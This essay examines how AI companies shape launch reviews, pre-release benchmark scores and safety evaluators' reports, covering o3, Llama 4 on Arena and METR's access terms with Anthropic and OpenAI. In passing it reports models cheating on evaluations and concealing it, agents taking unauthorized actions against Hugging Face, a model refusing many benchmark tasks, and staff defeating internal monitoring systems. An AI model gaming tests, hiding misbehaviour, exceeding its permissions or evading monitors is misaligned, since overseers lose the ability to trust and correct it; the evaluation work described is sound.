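An invented example shows how far selection alone can raise the average review. Suppose 20 reviewers would honestly score a new model from 1 to 10, with two reviewers at each score, for an average of 5.5. The company can invite only five, and it knows what score each would give. It invites the two who would give a 10, the two who would give a 9 and one who would give an 8. Their average is 9.2, although nobody has changed their opinion or left anything out.

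Real companies can't know in advance what reviewers will think, but they can make predictions from old reviews. If this makes a company half as effective at finding enthusiasts, the average rises by half as much, to 5.5 + ½ × (9.2 − 5.5) = 7.35.

| How the company chooses its five | Expected average | Chance that five picked at random would average at least this |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.5 | 50% |
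| Half as effectively as possible | 7.35 | 5.8% |
| With perfect knowledge | 9.2 | 0.013% |

The last column comes from counting the 15,504 possible groups of five reviewers from the 20. Only two groups average 9.2, because the company can choose either of the two reviewers who would give an 8. In total, 904 groups average at least 7.35.

A rise from 5.5 to 7.35 could easily persuade someone to pay for a model they would otherwise skip. But about one in 17 randomly drawn panels would be that favourable, so a single such launch is weak evidence that the company chose reviewers for their favourable views. If five launches in a row had panels like this, each freshly chosen, luck would be a very poor explanation.

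The example leaves out that reviewers' scores depend on what they use the model for, which probably mattered for GPT-5. A company that invited only programmers to test a model that was good at programming could get an average well above 5.5 without looking at any past reviews.

### The worst day to review a model

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, said on launch day that the day a model comes out is the worst day to review it, because there is too much the reviewer doesn't know. He repeated the point after the backlash. His boyfriend works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, a material connection that Newton discloses at the top of his columns. His podcast, Hard Fork, still discussed GPT-5 that week, drawing on its hosts' initial testing and a briefing with Altman.

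The GPT-5 launch supports Newton's view in two ways. Early testers formed their opinions before the router broke, so their reviews overrated what users got on release day. A reviewer who started at release might have spent the afternoon with the broken router and underrated what users got a day later. Writers who took about a week, such as Mowshowitz and the reviewer for Understanding AI, reached verdicts between these extremes. They weren't necessarily right, but they had seen the product after the first repairs.

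Willison expressed a similar view in May 2026, when Google announced many products that nobody could use yet. He wrote that he preferred to write about products in general availability, and that previews had sometimes failed to match what the public later got. He didn't mention GPT-5, so he may have had other products in mind. His preference also wasn't a strict rule, since only a month earlier he had used preview access to GPT-5.5 and reported on the model when it came out.

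Developers may need to know within hours whether to switch models, and Willison's early notes on 7 August 2025 helped them by listing the GPT-5 models' prices, how much text they could handle and when their training data ended. He also compared the prices with those of the main competitors. A million input tokens (short pieces of text) cost $1.25 with GPT-5 and $15 with Claude Opus 4.1.

People used this information. The review got more than 640 points on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and the discussion there, as reproduced by frontpage, began partly with those details. One reader said the training dates were good to know, and another complained that they were surprisingly early. Another blogger, Durner, sent his readers to Willison's price table instead of making his own.

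Facts of this kind don't depend much on whether the reviewer was a guest or whether the router was working. A price, for example, is the same for everyone who pays it, and a reader can check it in a minute. Verdicts such as "closest to AGI" depend much more on the model version, the settings and the user. Birchtree makes roughly the same distinction, advising people to be as excited as they like on the first day but to avoid saying anything definitive. Early access gave Willison two weeks to prepare his notes. If an embargoed reviewer published only such notes at launch and saved the verdict until after using the released product for a week, readers would still get most of the benefit of early access.

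Reviewers who waited a week to publish would lose some attention. *GPT-5 Is Here* was written after its author had read reviews by Mollick, Cowen, Latent Space and several others, and a review published a week later would have come too late for the article to include.

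## Benchmark scores obtained before release

A benchmark score from an outside group carries more authority than a company's own figures or an early tester's opinion, and it usually deserves to. The group has no model to sell, tests every model the same way, and often keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

When the group tests a model before release, though, the company still picks the version and sometimes the settings, and it may be able to decide when a score appears or whether it appears at all. Even if the group does its own work perfectly, the score it publishes can be a poor guide to the product. There is direct evidence of this in AI, because other people can run the same test on the public model after release.

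Some disagreement between scores is normal. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, ran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 16 times on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model averaged 55%, while Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings. So a launch score that later looks ten points too high doesn't prove that the company tested a special version.

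### The o3 scores

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which it did not release until the following April. Two benchmark scores made the announcement remarkable.

One pre-release score was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that people find easy and AI models had found very hard. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tested o3 at two levels of compute "at OpenAI's direction". Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles at the lower level, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The larger run exceeded the $10,000 spending limit for ARC Prize's public ranking. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, it cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

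ARC Prize presented the scores alongside Sam Altman at OpenAI's own event, which makes it look close to the company, but its written report was frank. It called o3 a genuine breakthrough but said the model still failed some very easy puzzles and wasn't AGI. It disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

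The other score was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. OpenAI said that o3 had solved just over 25% of them, while models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had run the test itself.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI required it to get permission before revealing this. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only in time for the o3 announcement. Even then, it named OpenAI as a partner without explaining what OpenAI could see. The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

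Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Those 50 would let Epoch AI test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. Since the set wasn't finished in January, it can't have been much of a check on the December score.

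Epoch AI admitted that, even under the contract, it had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and that it should have been more open with them.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and both groups published tests of it within a week. For almost four months before the release, outsiders could not check the announced scores.

| Test | Announced in December 2024 | Released model in April 2025 |
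|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 41% at low reasoning effort, 53% at medium |
| ARC-AGI-1, 172 times the computing | 87.5% | No reliable score at high effort |
| FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% |

According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model from the one it previewed. The released model could handle images, had less computing available for each answer, had extra training for chat and other products, and hadn't been trained directly on the ARC puzzles. These all changed at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed to the drop in score.

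At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, but 82% of those were right, which is higher than the 75.7% from December. ARC Prize left this result out of its ranking because the earliest answers tended to be for puzzles that were easier for models. At medium effort, o3 failed to return seven answers, which ARC Prize marked wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%.

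Epoch AI offered three possible explanations, quoted by BusinessGhana, for why its FrontierMath score was lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing power, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's December score came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's result, but the higher score got the attention, and a month later Fortune was still quoting only that one.

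There is no good evidence for the less charitable explanation that OpenAI had trained o3 on FrontierMath's answers, and a later model's results give it little support. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems that Epoch AI had held back. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the former and 42% of the latter. In a smaller set of harder problems, it solved 25% of the former and 55% of the latter. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 53 problems held back in the main set, Epoch AI could easily have missed a real ten-point advantage.

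Epoch AI concedes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. That suspicion also hurts the credibility of honest results, as with NVIDIA's threat to Hardware Unboxed.

### Llama 4 and the private variants

LMArena's Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no answer key that could leak. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

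In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Users were confused because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a different version from the one available to users.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta had not been clear enough about the version of Llama 4 it entered. Meta had tuned that version to produce answers that people prefer. Its name ended in "Experimental", which was some warning, but few people reading a ranking would guess from that word that they couldn't get the model. LMArena promised to add the public version to the site, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for inspection, and said it was updating its rules. LMArena shares the blame because it had helped Meta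 test Llama 4 and then put the experimental version in its ranking.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking had a much wider problem. They looked for unreleased models in random samples of the site's comparisons from January to March 2025, and found 27 from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. A company could test many variants in private, release the one that scored best, and leave the other scores unpublished.

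Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They say they began their study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. This gave them a motive to find fault, but they also ran a useful experiment in which they secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

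LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap was only noise. That is true, but a company that enters many variants and keeps the best one benefits from this noise. LMArena also said that it published only the score of the model a company released. That answer disappointed Willison because it didn't address the possibility of picking the winner from dozens of private attempts.

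### The best of 27

Noise alone can raise the best score among several variants. Suppose a company enters 27 variants that are all equally good, and each one's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0σ above its true value.

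In its reply, LMArena found that testing 50 variants, with 3,000 votes, would raise the best score by around 11 points. The best of 50 scores should be 2.25σ too high on average, so σ is about 5 points. The margins of error in Cohere's experiment were about ±21 points. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, σ was about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score | If σ is 5 points | If σ is 11 points |
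|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 | 25 |

A model with a 22-point advantage wins about 53% of votes against an equally good model. Few users would notice the difference, but it could move the model past several others in a crowded ranking.

The simulation by Singh and colleagues produced larger gains, but their paper reports the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation mixed up noise with real differences between variants. If one variant really is better, a test that helps the company find it serves its purpose. LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the bias, since noise alone would be very unlikely to add 100 points.

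It also points out that the bias fades as people vote on the released model. But by then, many people have already seen the ranking. In Llama 4's case, more votes would only have given a more precise score to a model that the public couldn't use.

Choosing among variants is also more reliable than choosing friendly reviewers, because a company can see a variant's score before deciding whether to release it but has to guess what a reviewer will think of its model.

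Private testing also lets companies collect visitors' requests and use them for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still suggests that a company could train for this style of test, and the added data had limited benefits for the model on other tasks.

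### What benchmark groups do in 2026

Arena has mostly closed the loophole that Meta used. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the model it submits is identical to the one it will release. It must then release the model within two weeks of the score appearing. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena takes the model off the ranking until it can retest it. Arena also marks scores from pre-release votes as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

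Companies can still test several variants anonymously on Arena, get the results in private and withdraw a variant early. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 there under the name "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena's policy includes neither, so readers can't tell whether the developer of a new model in first place tested one variant or 40.

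Arena also sells detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. The Next Web (2026) reported that this service had reached annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026. There is no evidence that customers get better scores, and public voting would make better scores hard to sell. The sales are still a material connection between Arena and its customers, and Arena's evaluation policy has no rule about models from paying customers.

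ARC Prize accepts money from AI companies too, and five of them became sponsors in November 2025. Under its current policy, ARC Prize names its donors and doesn't let them delay results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing its models. No run can cost more than $10,000, which would now rule out the run in which o3 scored 87.5%. When ARC Prize tests a model early, it publishes the score no later than 30 days after release. If the company decides not to release the model, there is no deadline, so a bad score could stay private. ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements with some developers, and its policy doesn't set out their terms.

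The need to keep questions secret can also prevent a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms would have let Anthropic retain ARC Prize's private puzzles.

Settings are harder to deal with because there may be no single fair choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored very low on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of small games. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official software limited the model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes software that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions.

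ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in tests that September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features. Many reports then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage did this too. Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% would have been fairer, and the improvement would still have been very impressive. ARC Prize had labelled both results clearly, but reports didn't always include the label.

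Epoch AI has become much more open since the o3 announcement. In June 2025 it was still deciding whether to test unreleased models, and worried that NDAs would stop it from sharing what it learned. When it tested GPT-5.4 before release in 2026, it said so in its post about the results, and also stated who had funded FrontierMath and exactly which problems and solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It promises to disclose sponsorship and access to data, though this promise doesn't clearly cover every condition in a testing agreement.

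The benchmark questions can still contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. All earlier scores, including both of o3's, came from the flawed versions.

A group can avoid some of these problems by testing the public model as soon as it comes out. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* gives 24 hours after release as its usual target for leading models, and rules out payment for results, for changes of method or for a listing. Waiting a day seems worthwhile to get a score from the product people can buy. But even after release, it can be unclear which model produced an answer. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only a separate log recorded this, so an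 evaluator who read just the answers could have given Fable 5 a score that was partly Opus's.

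## Safety evaluators and the right to publish, 2025–2026

Once a model is on sale, anyone can rerun a benchmark on it. Safety evaluators also study things that never go on sale, such as the system a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. If the company cuts a finding about that system from an evaluator's report, customers will not rediscover it. The right to publish therefore matters more to safety evaluators than to other early testers, and in 2026 it became the subject of a dispute with Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence in this section comes from the AI industry itself, though much of it consists of evaluators' own accounts of companies they hope to keep working with.

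### What the evaluators do

METR tests how well models act on their own. Its tests cover AI research and development because a model that could do this work alone might greatly speed up the arrival of its successors. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would deceive the people in charge of it. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute tests for several dangers and tries to get past models' safeguards.

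METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, on five tasks through the API. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR wanted to know whether the new model would dramatically speed up AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

Commentators rely on these reports because they could rarely run the same tests themselves, and certainly not before launch. For example, eWeek's news story *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* is based on METR's June 2026 evaluation of the model. The score in the headline is a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. METR (2026) found that Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code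 that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered neither number robust.

Companies also rely on evaluators. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions METR's testing just before the results of Anthropic's own test of alignment, or how well the model follows what people intend. A hurried reader could easily conclude that METR had checked alignment, which METR did not attempt to assess in its summary.

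Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model states that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". But METR had warned that it did not intend to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, since a result can be consistent with a claim without testing it, but someone who read only Anthropic's summary would probably give METR's work more weight than METR did.

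### How long they get

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
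| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

The last two figures come from METR's summaries, and the others from company and evaluator documents that miclchen quotes. All are below the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic said the testing of Sonnet 4.5 was on "fairly short notice".

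Early-access windows haven't clearly lengthened as models have become more capable. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Less than a year later, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about five times as long, though METR had little confidence in that estimate.

A week can be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, because a few clear successes prove it, but showing that a model can't do something is much harder. In June 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It couldn't, and said that doing so through testing alone would require developing more hard tasks (METR, 2026). An evaluator may not discover that its tasks are too easy until it has access to the model, when it may have only days left to write harder ones.

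A short window also makes it hard to recover when a test goes wrong. When METR threw out Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks. Its estimate became 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. With another month, it could perhaps have repaired the tasks and run them again.

Evaluators who run out of time for their own tests have to rely more on what the company gives them. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Its own tests were supplementary. METR probably interprets such information better than a journalist would, but if Anthropic's figures were wrong, METR's conclusion might be wrong too.

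Finally, the company gets little time to act on what evaluators find. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. OpenAI could have fixed a small problem in that time, but fixing a serious one would have meant postponing a highly anticipated launch.

Starting evaluations earlier would help, but the results may then describe an older version of the model. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, after testing a version it elsewhere called "Model 3 Early". The observations came out on 9 November. By then, METR had published a much better-informed assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic, and it told readers to consult that instead.

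### Who can change the report

METR published its report on GPT-5 the day the model was released. The report examined the risks that the model might automate AI R&D, copy itself and operate outside human control, or sabotage people's work. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* praises the report for being unusually open about the NDA and legal review that came with METR's access. Readers could therefore learn on release day that OpenAI had done more than supply the model.

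METR explained the arrangement in more detail in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had signed a standard NDA, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, the company's communications and legal staff "required review and approval of this post". METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions alone. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

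In the approved report, METR wrote that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR also praised OpenAI for catching and sharing such incidents.

Under Anthropic's arrangement for pre-release tests, METR writes a first draft, Anthropic can review and edit it, and METR signs off on the final text, which appears in the system card. METR can presumably refuse to sign a version it thinks is misleading. But readers see only the agreed wording, so they can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a typo or persuaded METR to remove a harsh sentence.

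METR has published unfavourable verdicts on Anthropic's work. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. That May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR is evidently willing to criticize a company that gives it access, but readers might never learn of a report that a company blocked.

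### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It repeated the principle in a 22 September document but added that it needed to protect confidential information and intellectual property, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

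On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's staff would attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That money covers both the evaluations and building up the two companies' abilities in this field.

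Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The payments and Accenture's use of Claude Code are both material connections, although the payments may not have much influence on a firm that size, which has plenty of other clients.

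On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been less generous in negotiations with evaluators than in their public promises. Two people familiar with the discussions said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators embedded at one company could carry its secrets to another, and discussed having employees watch them work and barring them from working at a rival at the same time.

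Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that, according to two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by newer partners while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators tell readers when it had made large cuts.

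Both replies describe more freedom than METR formally had. In June, OpenAI had required METR to get approval for its whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol. A week after the Reuters story, METR published a review that Anthropic had held the right to veto, even though the two had worked together for at least a year. METR says neither company used its power to change a conclusion in those two reports, so the replies may accurately describe what usually happens. But when an evaluator has unfavorable findings, both it and its readers have to consider what the contract allows.

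### What Anthropic can cut

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. The most detailed account of the terms is 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), which reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, roughly at the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

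Anthropic withholds customers' data, legally privileged communications and information about how its models are built. It can make an exception for information about how its models are built if that information is especially relevant to a risk and someone inside the company explicitly approves. On everything else, it encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

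Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the third.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow inquiry needs, as decided by Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader | No approval needed. Anthropic can require cuts in set categories, and the evaluator can say whether it thinks they were justified |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Same as tier 2 |

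Anthropic therefore cannot stop METR from publishing an analysis of its risks, incidents or safeguards. It can make METR remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic has the final say on whether information belongs in a category, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports. METR may publicly disclose what access and information it received and object to a cut, but it cannot publish the removed text to support its objection.

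This arrangement is much better than a veto, but Anthropic decides how broadly to interpret the categories, and no outside body settles disputes. The right to complain helps most when METR can describe what is missing without revealing the confidential information itself.

OpenAI's terms are less clear. It announced its plan for testing during training without any terms, and its September document, as Radar Digital describes it, supports both editorial autonomy and confidentiality without specifying what happens when they conflict. Testing during training would give evaluators more time and OpenAI a better chance to fix what they found. It would also involve unfinished models and training methods, which competitors would especially like to know about, so OpenAI would have more reasons to demand cuts to evaluators' reports than with a nearly finished product.

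### What METR has published since

METR published its next report on Anthropic on 20 October, under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and improved some of their methods in response to its comments.

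The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But, as 春夏冬 recounts, they thought this was mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Anthropic allowed the review to be published despite these criticisms.

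On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had succeeded in a similar attempt at Anthropic in March.

The most revealing example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had far more internal information than it gets for an ordinary pre-release test. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that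 some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing secrets.

For this assessment Anthropic could cut any non-public information, not just a few agreed categories, so METR may have been working under different terms from those announced three weeks earlier. The summary for Mythos 5.2, published four days later, also followed the older arrangement, so the METR text in the system card on release day was one that Anthropic had been free to edit. Neither report clearly showed the October terms in use.

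### Deeper access, more cuts

Deep access has produced findings that no outsider could have reached. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just under two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

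Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would naturally have imagined a much lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without the private report, METR would have had much less reason to question Anthropic's wording.

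For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's private report, which included cases of worrying model behavior and showed how the company's monitoring had responded. After seeing these cases, they thought that some sabotage risks were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They asked Anthropic to release four of the items it had withheld.

Deeper access also gives evaluators more material that a company will want to keep secret. METR's recent reports seem to fit this pattern, though not perfectly.

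| METR report (2026) | What METR had | Company's right | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning, answers to questions | Approve the post | None to conclusions or tone |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, August | Over 1,000 activity logs, six days at OpenAI | Remove non-public information | Structure, emphasis, clarity and tone; some marked omissions |
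| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's private risk report | Veto or cut anything | No cuts; minor wording and better methods |
| AI R&D assessment, November | Extensive internal information | Cut any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

The August report described a joint investigation with Redwood Research into OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorized actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators said they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions. But they changed the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, which can affect what readers conclude even if every fact stays in. The changes may well have been improvements, since the people who ran the agents could have spotted places where the draft was unfair, but readers can't compare the two versions to find out.

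The subject matter probably also explains part of the pattern. The November assessment was about how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and almost any detailed answer would interest a competitor. METR might have lost just as much evidence on that subject after a shorter visit.

If an evaluator publishes a verdict but can't show the evidence, the public has to trust its judgment. Ajeya Cotra of METR argued against relying on this trust in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026). Cotra wrote that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can and let other scientists draw their own conclusions. Publishing this evidence could also help companies learn from one another's safety work, which they find very hard to discuss in detail with competitors privately.

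Her other reason is that if evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a sloppy one, and a company could get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. She thought the report on Hugging Face came close to her standard, although it left out the investigators' prompts and code. The November assessment fell far short of that standard, even though the evaluator wanted to be open.

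Even so, deep access was the better choice in November. Without it, the public would have had only Anthropic's own account. Readers now have a second opinion from people with less reason to flatter Anthropic, along with a warning about how much is missing. But commentators should present that opinion as METR's judgment, because they can't check most of the evidence behind it.

Deep access is less attractive to evaluators if the company can also cut their conclusions. An evaluator who tests only the public model can publish everything, and a modest finding published with all its evidence may be more useful than an alarming one that is never published.

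### How good is the trade-secret argument?

The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable, because evaluators work with several competitors and a careless remark could give one of them valuable information about another. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It says it withholds details of how its models are built because a leak would be damaging and the details rarely matter to a risk assessment. It also says that some safety information could help malicious people. People who think AI is already developing too fast have another reason to support some redactions, since a leaked training method could speed up other companies' work.

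Hackers could also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models in March and used up a lot of its credits. In May, other attackers looked for weaknesses in its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) also says that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and that they discuss it by codename.

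METR wrote in June that it was "very reasonable" for companies to check reports for accidental disclosures. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, having seen both the full text and the public version, and found Anthropic's cuts "justified on balance".

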